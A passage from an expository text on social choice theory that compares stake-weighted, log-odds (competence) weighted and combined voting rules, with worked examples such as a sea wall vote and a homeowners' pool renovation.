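For example, suppose three voters value options A, B and C at (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Each has a best-to-worst difference of 1, so their weights are equal. If the first votes for A, the second for B and the third for C, the vote is tied. A tie-break could then pick A, which is worth 1 in total, instead of B, which is worth 3, for a loss of 2. Pairwise weights would avoid this loss, because the first voter has nothing at stake between A and B, and the other two prefer B.

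### Equal respect and autonomy

Brighouse and Fleurbaey have two other arguments that don't depend on adding up people's interests. People often defend equal votes by appealing to equal respect. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, for example, argues that some matters are irreducibly collective, and that equal consideration of people's interests in them requires equal power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this works only when stakes are roughly equal. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal power disrespects the people with most to lose, because it subjects them to the will of people who have little reason to care. They add that respect can be equal but low. A national government that settles every local question treats all towns alike, but it would respect them more if it let each one run its own affairs.

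The argument from autonomy starts with the idea that a person should make the decisions that concern only her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this to decisions that concern several people, arguing that those with more at stake should have more power. If everyone had equal power over every decision, including where each person may live, they would all have equally little autonomy. Stake weights would instead give a person all the votes on what she thinks or where she lives, if nobody else has a stake in it. On this view, basic liberties follow from the same principle as democracy rather than competing with it. The principle also gives some power to everybody with a stake, and only to them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it calls for some kind of world government, because many decisions now have worldwide consequences.

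These arguments support giving more power to people with larger stakes, but they don't determine how much more. Respecting someone with twice her neighbour's stake might mean giving her one and a half times the votes, or three times. Only the theorem yields exact proportions, and it does so by adding up interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard it as essential that power increases with stakes, but they don't insist on exact proportions.

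They also observe that turnout can approximate the effect of stake weights without giving anyone extra votes. If 40 percent of the electorate have high stakes and all of them vote, they win once fewer than two-thirds of the other 60 percent turn out.

### Power, and whether a vote is needed

One objection is that voting weight isn't the same as power, as with the voter mentioned earlier whose single vote can never affect the result. This doesn't undermine the theorem, because if the weights match the stakes, her single unit never changes which side has the larger total stake. It is more awkward for the arguments from respect and autonomy, since she has a real stake and no power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that small groups can't divide power finely. Between two voters, either one has all the power or they share it equally. Weights are easier to allocate, which is a good reason to apply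 the principle to them, but a voter like her still has no power.

Another objection is that a group that could measure everyone's stakes would already know the best option and wouldn't need to vote. The reply, as before, is that the size of a person's stake doesn't show which option they prefer. This is convincing in an example from *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* (Azrieli 2015), where an academic department must decide whether to offer a candidate a job. Professors in the candidate's field have the most to gain or lose, but they could be for or against hiring her. The reply is less convincing for the housing referendum, because anyone who knows why the renters have so much at stake also knows how they will vote. A city council that knew the stakes could therefore approve the taller buildings without a vote.

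Once the weights are fixed, a voter choosing between two options cannot gain by voting against her own preference. Setting the weights is harder, because people who are asked how much they have at stake have a reason to exaggerate.

### Stakes known only on average

Suppose the three members of a homeowners' association must decide whether to renovate the pool. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, use this example to explain why asking people how much they care achieves so little. A member who wants the renovation will report whatever figure makes it most likely, whether her true gain is 1 or 1,000. A voting rule is incentive-compatible if honesty is each member's best policy when everyone else is honest. Under such a rule, all figures in favour must give the renovation the same chance, averaged over what the others might report, and all figures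 against must give it the same chance as one another. On average, therefore, only the direction of a member's report can affect the outcome.

The association may still know from experience that some members usually have more at stake than others. In *Pareto efficiency and weighted majority rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) show that the incentive-compatible rule with the highest expected welfare is then a weighted majority rule, in which each person's weight corresponds to her expected gain when her favourite option wins. They assume two options, no side payments, and preferences that are independent across people.

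Azrieli derives the weights as follows. Let a be how much a person gains on average from A rather than B when she prefers A, and let b be how much she gains from B rather than A when she prefers B. After the vote, A is the better choice in expectation if

sum of a over A's supporters > sum of b over B's supporters.

Adding b for each of A's supporters to both sides gives

sum of (a + b) over A's supporters > sum of b over everybody.

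The right-hand side doesn't depend on how anyone votes, so this is a weighted majority rule with weights a + b and a fixed threshold. If a equals b for everyone, each person's weight is twice her average stake and the threshold is half the total weight, which is ordinary stake-weighted voting.

Suppose two members of the association gain 10 units from the renovation if they like it and lose 100 if they don't, while the third gains or loses 1. Their weights are 110, 110 and 2, and the threshold is 100 + 100 + 1 = 201. The association should renovate if and only if both heavier members are in favour. With a panel of judges, a difference between the losses from the two possible mistakes changed only the threshold. Here it also changes the weights, because the voters themselves bear the losses.

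Weighting votes by average stakes doesn't always produce the larger total. Suppose a renter gains either 20 or 180 units from a new building, with equal probability, and sixty homeowners lose 1 unit each. Her vote has a weight of 100, her average gain, so it outweighs the homeowners' combined 60 and the building is approved. Half the time this produces a net loss of 40, and half the time a net gain of 120, for an average gain of 40. Asking her how much she would gain wouldn't help, because she would say 180 in either case.

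When the voters are representatives, the stakes that matter are those of the people they represent. Azrieli mentions the US Senate, where California has far more residents than South Dakota but the same number of votes. The difference in stakes can be smaller than the difference in population, because one resident's gain may cancel another's loss within a state. If all the residents of a state want the same thing, its stake grows in proportion to its population. If their interests are independent, its typical net stake grows only with the square root of its population, so a state with 100 times as many people should have about ten times the weight.

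### The price of equal votes

Azrieli's "price of one person, one vote" is the share of expected welfare that a group loses by using the best rule that treats all voters alike instead of the best rule of any kind. He counts a person's stake as a gain if she gets her way and as a loss if she doesn't.

The table shows the loss for several ways of dividing 5 units of stake among three people, each equally likely to prefer either option.

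| Stakes | Best rule | Expected welfare, best rule | Expected welfare, equal votes | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67, 1.67, 1.67 | simple majority | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1.5, 1.5 | simple majority | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1 | first person decides | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17% |
| 4, 0.5, 0.5 | first person decides | 4.0 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 5, 0, 0 | first person decides | 5.0 | 2.5 | 50% |

Equal votes yield 2.5 units however unequal the stakes are, but the best rule yields more as the stakes become concentrated in one person. Azrieli proves that if everyone has the same probability of preferring A and each person's stake is the same in either direction, moving some of the stake from a person with more to a person with less never increases the loss from using equal votes. The loss is zero when all the stakes are equal. It can also be zero when they are slightly unequal, as in the second row, because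 any two people still outweigh the third.

These are average stakes. If people's stakes vary from one decision to the next, but nobody usually has more at stake than the others and the group can't predict who will in a particular decision, the group loses nothing by giving everyone an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on a stricter condition, roughly equal stakes, when they accept equal votes in general elections.

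In the worst case, one person has practically everything at stake, and the share of the achievable benefit lost by giving everyone an equal vote rises with the size of the group, from 50 percent for three people to about 99 percent for 10,000. In a large electorate her vote almost never decides the result, so she wins only about half the time, and her gains and losses nearly cancel out. These percentages count a defeat as negative. If it counted as zero, the share lost in the same case would never exceed 50 percent.

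The loss from counting votes equally instead of weighting them by stake is smaller when a landslide is likely. If the three people with stakes of 3, 1 and 1 each have a 90 percent chance of preferring A, the loss falls from 17 to 4 percent, because they usually agree. When people differ in how likely they are to prefer A, as renters and homeowners do, making stakes more equal can increase the loss. Making stakes more equal between two people with the same probability, such as two renters, still reduces it.

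Groups that insist on treating everyone alike can sometimes recover part of what they lose by giving everyone an equal vote. Suppose the two heavier members of the homeowners' association are each equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100, and the third is equally likely to gain or lose 1. With equal votes, the best rule is to renovate only if all three agree, which yields 2.6 units on average. The weighted rule yields 5. Azrieli and colleagues construct a rule that comes arbitrarily close to 5 without using members' identities, provided that members almost always have these typical values. Members report their gains or losses, and the renovation is approved if all three figures are positive, or if two members report +10 and the other reports −1. Since normally only the heavier members have gains as large as 10, they can in effect overrule the third.

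The rule must also approve the renovation in some cases that look absurd, such as three reports of −100, to keep everyone honest. Otherwise the third member could block the project more often by claiming a huge loss. The method works only if everybody knows the probabilities precisely. No rule of this kind would beat equal votes if honesty had to be each member's best policy whatever the others reported. The method beats every equal-vote rule in some groups of three or more, but never in groups of two.

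### Strong preferences with limited weight

None of the stake weights so far has a ceiling, so a person with a thousand times her neighbour's stake gets a thousand times the votes. Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019), in *Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice*, reach a different result for groups that know how strongly each voter prefers one candidate to another but can't compare one voter's interests with another's. They treat voters and candidates as points in a space, where a winner farther from a voter is worse for her. If she is three times as far from candidate Q as from candidate P, she prefers P with a strength of 3. They aim to keep the voters' total distance from the winner, divided by their total distance from the candidate with the smallest total, as low as possible in the worst case.

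With two candidates and no information about strength, the best achievable worst-case ratio is 3. Suppose the group also knows whether each voter's preference is stronger than some threshold τ. In one of the best rules, a weak preference counts as one vote. A strong preference counts as τ votes if τ is below 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and as (τ + 1)/(τ − 1) votes if τ is higher. Since the second expression falls as τ rises, no preference counts as more than about 2.41 votes. At a threshold of about 2.41, the worst-case ratio drops to 1.83. When the group knows which of several thresholds each preference exceeds, the weights rise with strength but stay bounded.

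The ceiling exists because electing Q instead of P can't change anybody's distance from the winner by more than D, the distance between the two candidates. A voter whose preference has strength α has a stake of at least (α − 1)/(α + 1) × D and at most D. A strength of 3 therefore means a stake between half of D and D, and a strength of 100 means a stake of nearly D. The range is wider for a voter with a weak preference. At a strength of 1.1, she may have only 5 percent of D at stake, or all of it if she is far from both candidates.

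Abramowitz and colleagues also consider elections in which people with weak preferences don't vote. If only people whose preference strength is at least 2 vote, and their votes count equally, the worst-case ratio is 2, which is better than the 3 the group can guarantee when everybody votes and nobody's preference strength is known. This fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's observation about turnout.

A rule with a good worst-case ratio can still produce a large loss. In the housing vote, a ceiling of 2.41 would give ten renters 24 votes against the homeowners' 90, and the proposal would fail. Suppose a renter's cost is 0 with the new buildings and 100 without them, and a homeowner's is 50.5 with them and 49.5 without. The total cost per 100 residents is then 5,455 if the city rejects the proposal and 4,545 if it accepts. The ratio is only 1.2, well within the guarantee of 1.83, because both totals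 include the large costs that homeowners bear either way. The city loses 910 units, as it did under simple majority rule.

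## An expert with little at stake: where the two rules disagree

Four people own land on the same stretch of coast and are voting on whether to build a sea wall. One is a coastal engineer with a small plot. She has 1 unit at stake and votes for the right option with probability 0.95. The other three are residents who each have 10 units at stake and vote for the right option with probability 0.6. All four err independently.

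With log-odds weights, the engineer has 2.94 votes and each resident has 0.41. The three residents have 1.22 votes together, so the engineer decides. With stake weights, the engineer has 1 vote and each resident has 10. Any two residents have 20 votes against at most 11, so the majority of residents decides regardless of the engineer's vote.

Which rule is better depends on what the wall would do. Suppose first a shared-answer case, in which the wall would either protect all four plots or, by shifting the currents, erode all four. The engineer is right with probability 0.95 and a majority of the residents with probability 0.648. If each person gains her stake when the group chooses the better option for her and nothing otherwise, letting the engineer decide yields 0.95 × 31 = 29.45 units on average, and letting the residents decide by majority yields 0.648 × 31 ≈ 20.09.

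Now suppose that the wall would protect some plots and erode others. Each plot is equally likely to be protected or eroded, independently of the others, and each owner votes according to what she thinks the wall would do to her own plot. If the engineer decides, she gets the better option for her plot with probability 0.95, which is worth 0.95 units. Each resident gets the better option with probability 0.5, which is worth 5 units, so the total is 15.95 units.

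If a majority of the residents decides, a resident is on the losing side only when both of the others vote against her, which happens a quarter of the time. The outcome therefore suits her with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55. The three residents get 16.5 units between them and the engineer gets 0.5, for a total of 17.0.

| | Engineer decides (log-odds weights) | Residents' majority (stake weights) |
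|---|---|---|
| Shared answer: probability of the right choice | 0.95 | 0.648 |
| Shared answer: expected welfare | 29.45 | 20.09 |
| Separate interests: expected welfare | 15.95 | 17.0 |

Each rule yields more in the case it was designed for, but by very different margins. The group loses 9.4 units if it uses stake weights when the answer is shared, but only about 1 unit if it uses log-odds weights when interests are separate. The second loss is small partly because the residents know little about their own plots. Tossing a coin would yield 15.5 units in either case. Even if all four knew their own interests perfectly, the residents' majority would yield only 23.0 of the 31 units, because no decision can suit everybody when interests conflict.

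Under the log-odds rule, a lone expert can dominate the vote like this only in a small group. Eight residents with a competence of 0.6 would outweigh the engineer if they all agreed.

### The best weights for separate interests

Stake weights are the best weights when everyone votes correctly for her own interests. The residents don't, so the stake theorem doesn't explain why the stake rule did better. The published version of Azrieli's paper on the price of equal votes treats unequal stakes and unequal information in two separate models, so neither covers a voter who has a stake and might be wrong about it.

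The best weight for such a voter is easy to derive. If a person with stake s and competence p votes for A, then A is better for her with probability p and B is better with probability 1 − p, given that the two were equally likely beforehand. Her expected gain from A rather than B is

s × p − s × (1 − p) = s(2p − 1).

If she votes for B, her expected gain from A is the same number with a minus sign. When interests are independent, nobody else's vote carries any information about hers, so the group can simply add up these numbers. Option A has the higher expected welfare exactly when

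sum of s(2p − 1) over the voters for A > sum of s(2p − 1) over the voters for B.

This is a weighted majority rule in which each weight is the stake times the accuracy margin, 2p − 1. The weight equals the stake when p = 1 and is zero when p = 0.5, however much the voter has at stake, because her vote then contains no information. If everybody has the same competence, the margin is the same for all and stake weights remain the best.

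In the sea wall vote, the engineer's weight is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 and each resident's is 10 × 0.2 = 2. Two residents still outweigh the third and the engineer together, so 17.0 units is the most any voting rule can achieve. If the engineer had a larger plot, with more than 2.2 units at stake, the best rule would follow her unless all three residents disagreed with her. With more than 6.7 units at stake, it would always follow her. Under plain stake weights, she would need more than 10 units to affect the outcome at all and more than 30 to decide it alone.

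The weight s(2p − 1) is a special case of a published theorem. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) study unions such as the European Union, where each country sends one representative to vote on behalf of all its citizens. They prove that if preferences are independent across countries, the rule with the highest expected welfare weights each representative's vote by the expected net benefit to the country's citizens, given that vote, if the option it supports wins. If 62 percent of citizens favour the option their representative votes for and 38 percent oppose it, and all care equally, the weight is 24 percent of the population, which is s(2p − 1) with the population as the stake s and 0.62 as the competence p.

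In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Every citizen is equally likely to prefer either option, and each representative follows the majority at home. If weights are proportional to population, the large country always decides. But its representative votes for what a given citizen wants only three-quarters of the time, so its best weight is 3 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 1.5, compared with 1 for each small country. Any two countries can then outvote the third. If a citizen gains 1 when she gets her way and loses 1 when she doesn't, total welfare averages 1.75 under this rule and 1.5 under proportional weights. Barberà and Jackson also point out that a large country should have less weight than a small one if its representative is a dictator whose votes are unrelated to what the population wants.

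The assumption of even priors ensures that each vote counts in the direction it was cast, provided the voter does better than chance. Suppose instead that one resident's plot lies so low that the wall has a 90 percent chance of benefiting her before her vote is considered. If she votes for the wall, Bayes' rule raises that probability to 93 percent, and her expected gain is 8.6 units. If she votes against it, the probability falls only to 86 percent, and her expected gain is still 7.1 units. A rule that maximizes expected welfare would therefore count her as a supporter even when she votes against the wall, which few voters would accept.

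### Three rules, three different winners

Weighting votes by s(2p − 1) led to the same decisions as stake weights in the sea wall vote, but it can also differ from both of the original rules. Suppose Gus, Hana and Ines vote on whether to close their street to cars. Gus has the most at stake but is barely more accurate than chance, while Hana has the least at stake and is the most accurate.

| | Stake | Competence | Log-odds weight | s(2p − 1) |
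|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 10 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Hana | 4 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 3.2 |
| Ines | 5 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 3.0 |

Stake weights make Gus a dictator, with 10 votes against the other two voters' combined 9. Log-odds weights make Hana the dictator instead, with 2.20 against 1.59. With weights of s(2p − 1), any two voters outweigh the third, so the rule is simple majority. The next table gives each rule's expected welfare, out of a total stake of 19.

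| Weights | Who decides | Separate interests | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Gus | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| Log-odds | Hana | 11.1 | 17.1 |
| s(2p − 1) | any two who agree | 11.3 | 16.4 |

Simple majority is the best rule here for separate interests, even though the voters all differ in both stake and competence. The stake rule does worst in both columns because it gives all the power to the person with the most to gain, who is wrong about his own interest almost half the time. Making Hana dictator gives a better result than the stake rule, even though her stake is the smallest, because she secures most of it.

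### Adding gains and multiplying odds

A weak judge's log-odds weight, as noted earlier, is about twice her accuracy margin. If m stands for the margin 2p − 1, the exact relation is

log(p/(1 − p)) = 2 × (m + m³/3 + m⁵/5 + ...).

When the margin m is small, the later terms hardly matter, and the log-odds weight is about twice the margin. So if everyone has the same stake and nobody judges much better than chance, the log-odds rule is also close to the best rule for separate interests. The approximation gets worse as p rises. At p = 0.95, the log-odds weight is 64 percent more than twice the margin, and as p approaches 1, the weight grows without limit while the margin approaches 1.

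The two weights diverge for highly competent voters because evidence about one fact combines differently from gains to several people. If all the votes are about whether the wall will hold, each vote multiplies the odds that it will, so a voter who is certain to be right should decide the matter, whatever the others think. If the votes are about different people's interests, the expected gains add up, so even a voter who is certain about her own interest should get no more weight than her stake.

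In *Condorcet Markets* (2023), Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi compare weighting votes by accuracy margin with weighting them by log-odds when the correct answer is the same for everyone. They show that weighting by accuracy margin always picks the option that the group's average belief favours. A betting market whose traders each maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth picks the same option, because its price settles at the average belief. To make such a market match log-odds weighting, they have to tax the winnings in a particular way.

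In one of their examples, one judge with a competence of 0.8 votes for A and three judges with a competence of 0.6 each vote for B. Weighting votes by accuracy margin gives a tie, 0.6 to 0.6, while weighting them by log-odds favors A, 1.39 to 1.22. If the same answer is right for all four, A is the correct choice, because the odds favor it by 4 to 3.375. If the four are voting on separate interests with equal stakes, the tie is correct, because one person expects to gain 0.6 of a stake from A and the other three each expect to lose 0.2.

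### A rule for every case

Shared answers and separate interests are the two extremes, and one rule covers both, along with everything in between. For each person j, let d(j) be +1 if A is better for her and −1 if B is. The group should choose A when

sum over everybody of s(j) × E[d(j) | all the votes] > 0.

The second factor is the expected direction of j's interest given all the votes. It equals twice the probability that A is better for her, minus 1, so it is close to +1 if the votes show that A almost certainly suits her and zero if they give no indication either way. The left-hand side is the expected total gain from choosing A rather than B. A rule that chooses A whenever this gain is positive does best for every pattern of votes, so no other rule can have higher expected welfare.

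Each earlier rule follows from this one under its own assumptions. If one option is right for everyone, d(j) is the same for all, so its expected value factors out of the sum. The sign of the sum then depends only on which option is more likely to be right, which can be found by weighting votes by log-odds. If interests are independent, only j's own vote is evidence about d(j), and the expected value is ±(2p − 1). If people also vote without error, the expected value is ±1, so votes are weighted by stake alone.

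In this formula, stakes apply to people's interests, while competence applies to the evidence about those interests. A person with a stake but no vote still has a term in the sum, and a voter with no stake can still affect other people's terms. So there is, in general, no reason to combine one person's stake with the same person's competence. The two go together in the separate-interests case only because each voter is the sole source of evidence about her own interest.

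The general rule often can't be written as fixed weights. Barberà and Jackson note that their theorem depends on independence across countries. Without independence, each country's vote would also be evidence about what citizens elsewhere want, and the best rule would have to depend on the whole pattern of votes.

### Two groups with opposed interests

Suppose people belong to one of two groups, A and B, and the members of each group share an interest. For example, the wall might affect all the plots on the north shore alike and all those on the south shore alike, with the effect on one shore unrelated to the effect on the other. Each vote is then evidence about what is good for the voter's own shore. The formula for this case is derived here using only Bayes' rule and is not a published theorem.

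Let S_A be the total stake of everyone in group A, including those without a vote. To get L_A, add up the log-odds weights of the group's members who vote for the wall and subtract the weights of those who vote against it. If the priors are even and errors are independent, the odds that the wall is good for group A are e^(L_A) to 1. The expected direction of the group's interest is therefore

(e^(L_A) − 1)/(e^(L_A) + 1) = tanh(L_A/2),

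where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The same holds for group B. The two groups together should build the wall when

S_A tanh(L_A/2) + S_B tanh(L_B/2) > 0.

If group B has nothing at stake, only the sign of L_A matters, so the formula becomes the log-odds rule for group A. If each group has one member, tanh(L/2) equals 2p − 1, so the weights are s(2p − 1) again.

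Say the north shore has three residents, each with a competence of 0.6, and a total stake of 30, and the south shore has three hotel owners, each with a competence of 0.9, and a total stake of 10. If the residents favour the wall by two to one and the hotel owners oppose it by two to one, the score is 30 × 0.2 = 6 for the wall and 10 × 0.8 = 8 against, so the groups shouldn't build it. If all the residents favour the wall and all the hotel owners oppose it, the score is 30 × 0.543 = 16.3 for and 10 × 0.997 = 10.0 against, so the groups should build it.

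No fixed set of weights can produce both decisions. In the first vote, each side leads by one vote in its own group, so the hotel owners can win only if a hotel owner's vote weighs more than a resident's. In the second vote, the residents can win only if three of them outweigh three hotel owners, which requires the opposite. Unequal weights within a group wouldn't help, since the first decision has to be the same whichever resident and whichever hotel owner dissents. The residents gain more from unanimity because they are weak judges, so a third agreeing vote adds a good deal to the evidence from the other two, whereas two hotel owners out of three already leave little doubt.

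When the evidence about both groups is weak, tanh(L/2) is close to L/2, and the score is about half of S_A × L_A + S_B × L_B. Each vote's weight is then the voter's log-odds times her group's total stake. When the evidence about both groups is strong, each tanh is close to +1 or −1, and the group with the larger total stake decides the outcome.

### Multiplying or adding the two weights

A simpler way to count both competence and stake is to weight each person's vote by stake times log-odds. This works well when interests are separate and judges are weak, because log-odds are then close to twice the accuracy margin, but it can go wrong in other cases. In the sea wall vote, the engineer would have 1 × 2.94 = 2.94 votes and each resident 10 × 0.41 = 4.1, so the majority of residents would decide. If the same answer were right for everyone, the group would then be right only 64.8 percent of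 the time instead of 95 percent. An expert with no stake would have no votes, even if everyone wanted only to know what she thought.

Multiplying the two weights can also give the wrong result in both cases at once. Suppose one voter has a stake of 6 and a competence of 0.95, and two others each have a stake of 5 and a competence of 0.85.

| Weights | First voter | Other two together | Who decides |
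|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 6 | 10 | any two who agree |
| Log-odds | 2.94 | 3.47 | any two who agree |
| s(2p − 1) | 5.4 | 7.0 | any two who agree |
| Stake × log-odds | 17.7 | 17.3 | first voter |

Stake weights, log-odds weights and s(2p − 1) all lead to simple majority, but multiplying stake by log-odds weight makes the first voter a dictator. Her stake and log-odds weight are each moderately larger than the other voters'. Neither is large enough to let her decide alone, but their product is. Letting her decide alone lowers the group's accuracy from 0.965 to 0.95 if the answer is shared, and lowers expected welfare from 11.1 to 10.7 if interests are separate.

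Adding the two weights avoids this mistake. If an option wins under both stake weights and log-odds weights, it also wins under any sum of them. But the sum mixes different units. Measuring stakes in cents instead of dollars makes the stake part a hundred times larger, which can change which option wins when nothing else has changed. The sum also gives weight to people who provide no information. Someone with a great deal at stake who votes by flipping a coin has a log-odds weight and an accuracy margin of zero, so both of the best rules would ignore her, while a weighted sum might let her vote decide the outcome.

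One way to combine the two rules in the sea wall vote is to weight each person's vote by her stake plus k times her log-odds weight. If k is less than 3.5, the residents' majority decides, and if k is more than 16.8, the engineer decides. For values in between, the engineer decides unless all three residents vote against her. This intermediate rule is right 90 percent of the time when the same answer is right for everyone, compared with 95 percent for the engineer alone. When interests are separate, it yields 16.6 units, compared with 17.0 for the residents' majority. It ranks second of the three rules in both cases, so it maximizes neither objective.

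The intermediate rule can be best, however, when the owners don't know whether the wall would affect all four plots alike or each plot separately. Let q be the probability that it affects them alike. Applying the general formula to every pattern of votes shows that the residents' majority should decide if q is below 5 percent, the intermediate rule is best if q is between 5 and 29 percent, and the engineer should decide if q is higher. The threshold for letting the engineer decide is this low because good judgment is worth much more when the wall would affect all the plots alike. The owners would have to estimate q to know which rule to use, and no choice of k can replace that estimate.

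### Should experts vote or persuade?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey conclude that extending their principle from stakes to competence would be a mistake. They want experts to persuade other voters instead, except where everyone has the same interests. For that case they cite Ben-Yashar and Nitzan's theorem as a counterpart to their own. Where interests diverge, they are more tentative, writing that they "tend to think" persuasion is preferable.

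They count influence over other voters as legitimate when it comes from political skill or the ability to give reasons, and as illegitimate when it comes from charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats, bribes or the strength of organized groups. On their account, influence is legitimate if the voter has thought about publicly stated reasons and accepted them, because the opinion is then her own. Ideally, a person's formal power and illegitimate influence taken together would be proportional to her stake. They admit that they have no way to measure this, so they settle for suppressing illegitimate influence where possible and making formal power proportional to stake.

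By this test, the engineer may show her neighbours tidal charts and explain what they mean, but she shouldn't win votes merely because people know she is an engineer. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a resident who can't follow the calculations has little except the engineer's reputation to judge by, and may be right to rely on it.

Still, the sea wall vote supports the case for persuasion. If the answer is shared and the engineer convinces two of the three residents, they will outvote the third under stake weights, and the group will be right 95 percent of the time, as often as if the engineer had all the power. If interests are separate, persuasion does better than any set of weights could. Suppose the engineer can judge the effect on each of the other plots as well as on her own, with independent errors, and the owners believe her. Each resident's competence then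 rises from 0.6 to 0.95, and the residents' majority yields 22.25 units instead of 17.0. In conversation, the engineer can give a different prediction for each of the four plots, which she can't do by voting on one proposal.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey make a similar argument about firms. They argue that the evidence suggests autonomy and democracy make workers more productive, and that experts can still be useful in a firm where everyone has a say. They are replying to people who defend managers' authority on the ground that companies run better when workers submit to technical experts.

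But residents may not listen, or may have to vote before they have had time to understand. The strongest argument for giving the engineer more votes is that her vote may be evidence about the residents' interests as well as her own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey object that expertise doesn't incline anyone to advance other people's interests, but she may not need that inclination. If the plots are close together, what is good for hers is probably good for her neighbours' too, so even a purely selfish vote is some evidence about their interests. The general formula then gives her vote extra influence because of the residents' stakes, with little contribution from her own.

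Suppose that each resident's interest matches the engineer's vote with probability r, and that once her vote is known, the residents' interests are independent of one another. At r = 0.5, her vote gives no information about their interests, so the residents' majority should decide. Her vote should prevail over a two-to-one majority of residents once r is above about 0.52, and over all three once r is above about 0.59. These thresholds are low because the residents are poor judges. If they were each right about their own plots 90 percent of the time, her vote should prevail over all three only if r were above about 0.89.

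So the disagreement is partly about whether, as a matter of fact, an expert's vote is better evidence of what is good for people than their own votes are. The group can't tell this from her competence on technical questions or her record on her own plot. It would need to know how often her votes have matched the residents' interests, which requires a measure of those interests other than the residents' votes.

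Evidence of this kind wouldn't answer the objection that technical knowledge doesn't give anyone a right to represent others. A resident could accept that the engineer's vote is the best available guide to her interests and still object to losing her home because of a decision by someone with a tenth as much at stake. The arguments from respect and autonomy support her objection even if the engineer turns out to be right.

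## Stake-weighted voters who misjudge their own interests

The theorem behind stake weights assumes that people vote for whatever is actually better for them. In chapter 5 of *Democracy and the Common Good*, Berndt Rasmussen finds that even if people sometimes misjudge this, a large electorate using stake weights will still almost certainly pick the option with the larger total gain, provided that the average vote is more likely than not to go to that option. This condition can fail even when every voter is a fairly good judge of their own interests.

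### Serving one's own end and serving the common interest

Berndt Rasmussen measures each voter's competence in two ways. *End-competence* is the probability that she correctly judges which option serves her own end, whether that end is her self-interest or the common interest. *CJT-competence* (short for Condorcet jury theorem) is in effect the probability that she votes for the option in the common interest.

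CJT-competence equals end-competence for anyone who tries to vote for the common good and for anyone who would gain from the collectively better option. For a self-interested voter who would lose from that option, CJT-competence is one minus end-competence, so it is zero if she never misjudges her own interest. If all voters are self-interested and each is right about her own interest 75 percent of the time, those who would gain from the better option vote for it with probability 0.75, and those who would lose from it do so with probability 0.25.

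Suppose A is the better option overall, people with a share x of the total stake would gain from it, and everyone judges her own interest correctly with the same probability p. With stake weights, A's average lead as a share of all the votes is

x(2p − 1) − (1 − x)(2p − 1) = (2x − 1)(2p − 1).

If 60 percent of the stake is on A's side and each voter has a probability p of 0.75 of judging their own interests correctly, A's expected lead shrinks from 20 points to 10. Mistakes that are equally common on both sides reduce the expected lead but don't reverse it, and chance is less likely to reverse it in a larger electorate.

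The political scientist Nicholas Miller had already proved this for equal stakes in *Information, Electorates, and Democracy* (1986). If all voters recognize their own interests with the same probability p, above one half, the probability that the majority's interests prevail rises towards 1 as the electorate grows. Berndt Rasmussen reached an equivalent result independently and credits Miller with the earlier one. The result requires the majority's share to stay constant as the electorate grows. If only 501 people out of 1,001 would gain from A and p is 0.75, A wins about 51 percent of the time, although the group loses just one person's stake when the wrong option wins.

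Unequal accuracy is more dangerous. Berndt Rasmussen reworks an example from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in which one option is better for 40 percent of a group and the other for 60 percent. The 40 percent all vote for their own interest. The 60 percent try to vote for the common good, but a fifth of them misjudge which option serves it, so the option that suits the minority wins 52 to 48. Berndt Rasmussen attributes this result to the mistakes rather than to the mixture of motives, which Wolff blamed. She seems to be right, since the result would be the same if the 60 percent had voted selfishly and made as many errors.

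### Several votes in one hand

Giving voters more votes when they have more at stake violates the independence that jury theorems usually assume. A voter with three votes casts them all the same way, so they can't be treated as the votes of three separate voters.

Berndt Rasmussen uses copying to show how much harm this can do. Five people have one vote each and CJT-competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.41, 0.4 and 0.4, which average 0.602. If one 0.9 voter always copies the other, and one 0.4 voter always copies the other, the group behaves like three voters, any two of whom decide the outcome, and its accuracy is 0.5978. That is slightly below the members' average competence, whereas the majority would be more accurate than that average if all five voted independently.

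| | Average competence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All five independent | 0.602 | 0.703 |
| Two copy | 0.602 | 0.598 |
| Two copy, and the middle voter always opposes the weak pair | 0.640 | 0.900 |

In the last row, the middle voter's competence has to rise to 0.6, because she is right whenever the weak pair is wrong. That increase alone would raise the group's competence to 0.708. The rest of the improvement comes from someone always cancelling one of the weak pair's votes, so that the strong pair decides. Berndt Rasmussen infers that opposition between people can offset the dependence within each person's bundle of votes, but a group is unlikely to have members opposed in such a helpful pattern.

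Two people with two votes each and one person with a single vote would produce the same 0.598 as the copying. With copying, 0.602 is the average of five people, but with these three people it is the average over their five votes, and their own average is only 0.57. The drop from 0.703 to 0.598 measures the damage better than a comparison with either average.

To recover near-certainty, Berndt Rasmussen turns to a 1992 theorem by Krishna Ladha that allows some dependence. She needs three things: a large number of votes, an average CJT-competence above one half, and votes that are "on average tolerably correlated". To check the last, take every pair of votes, find the probability that both go to the right option, and average over the pairs. As the number of votes grows, this figure has to approach the square of the average competence. In the five-voter example it is 0.348 without copying and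 0.381 with it. (Berndt Rasmussen prints 0.4506 for the latter, which appears to be a slip.)

If different people's errors are independent, the condition on pairs means that no one may keep a sizeable share of the votes as the electorate grows. Berndt Rasmussen points out that giving everybody a million times as many votes wouldn't help, because each person's share would stay the same. Suppose 900 people have one vote each, 100 people have 50 each, and all have the same chance of voting for the better option. As a group, they are about as reliable as 139 people with one vote each.

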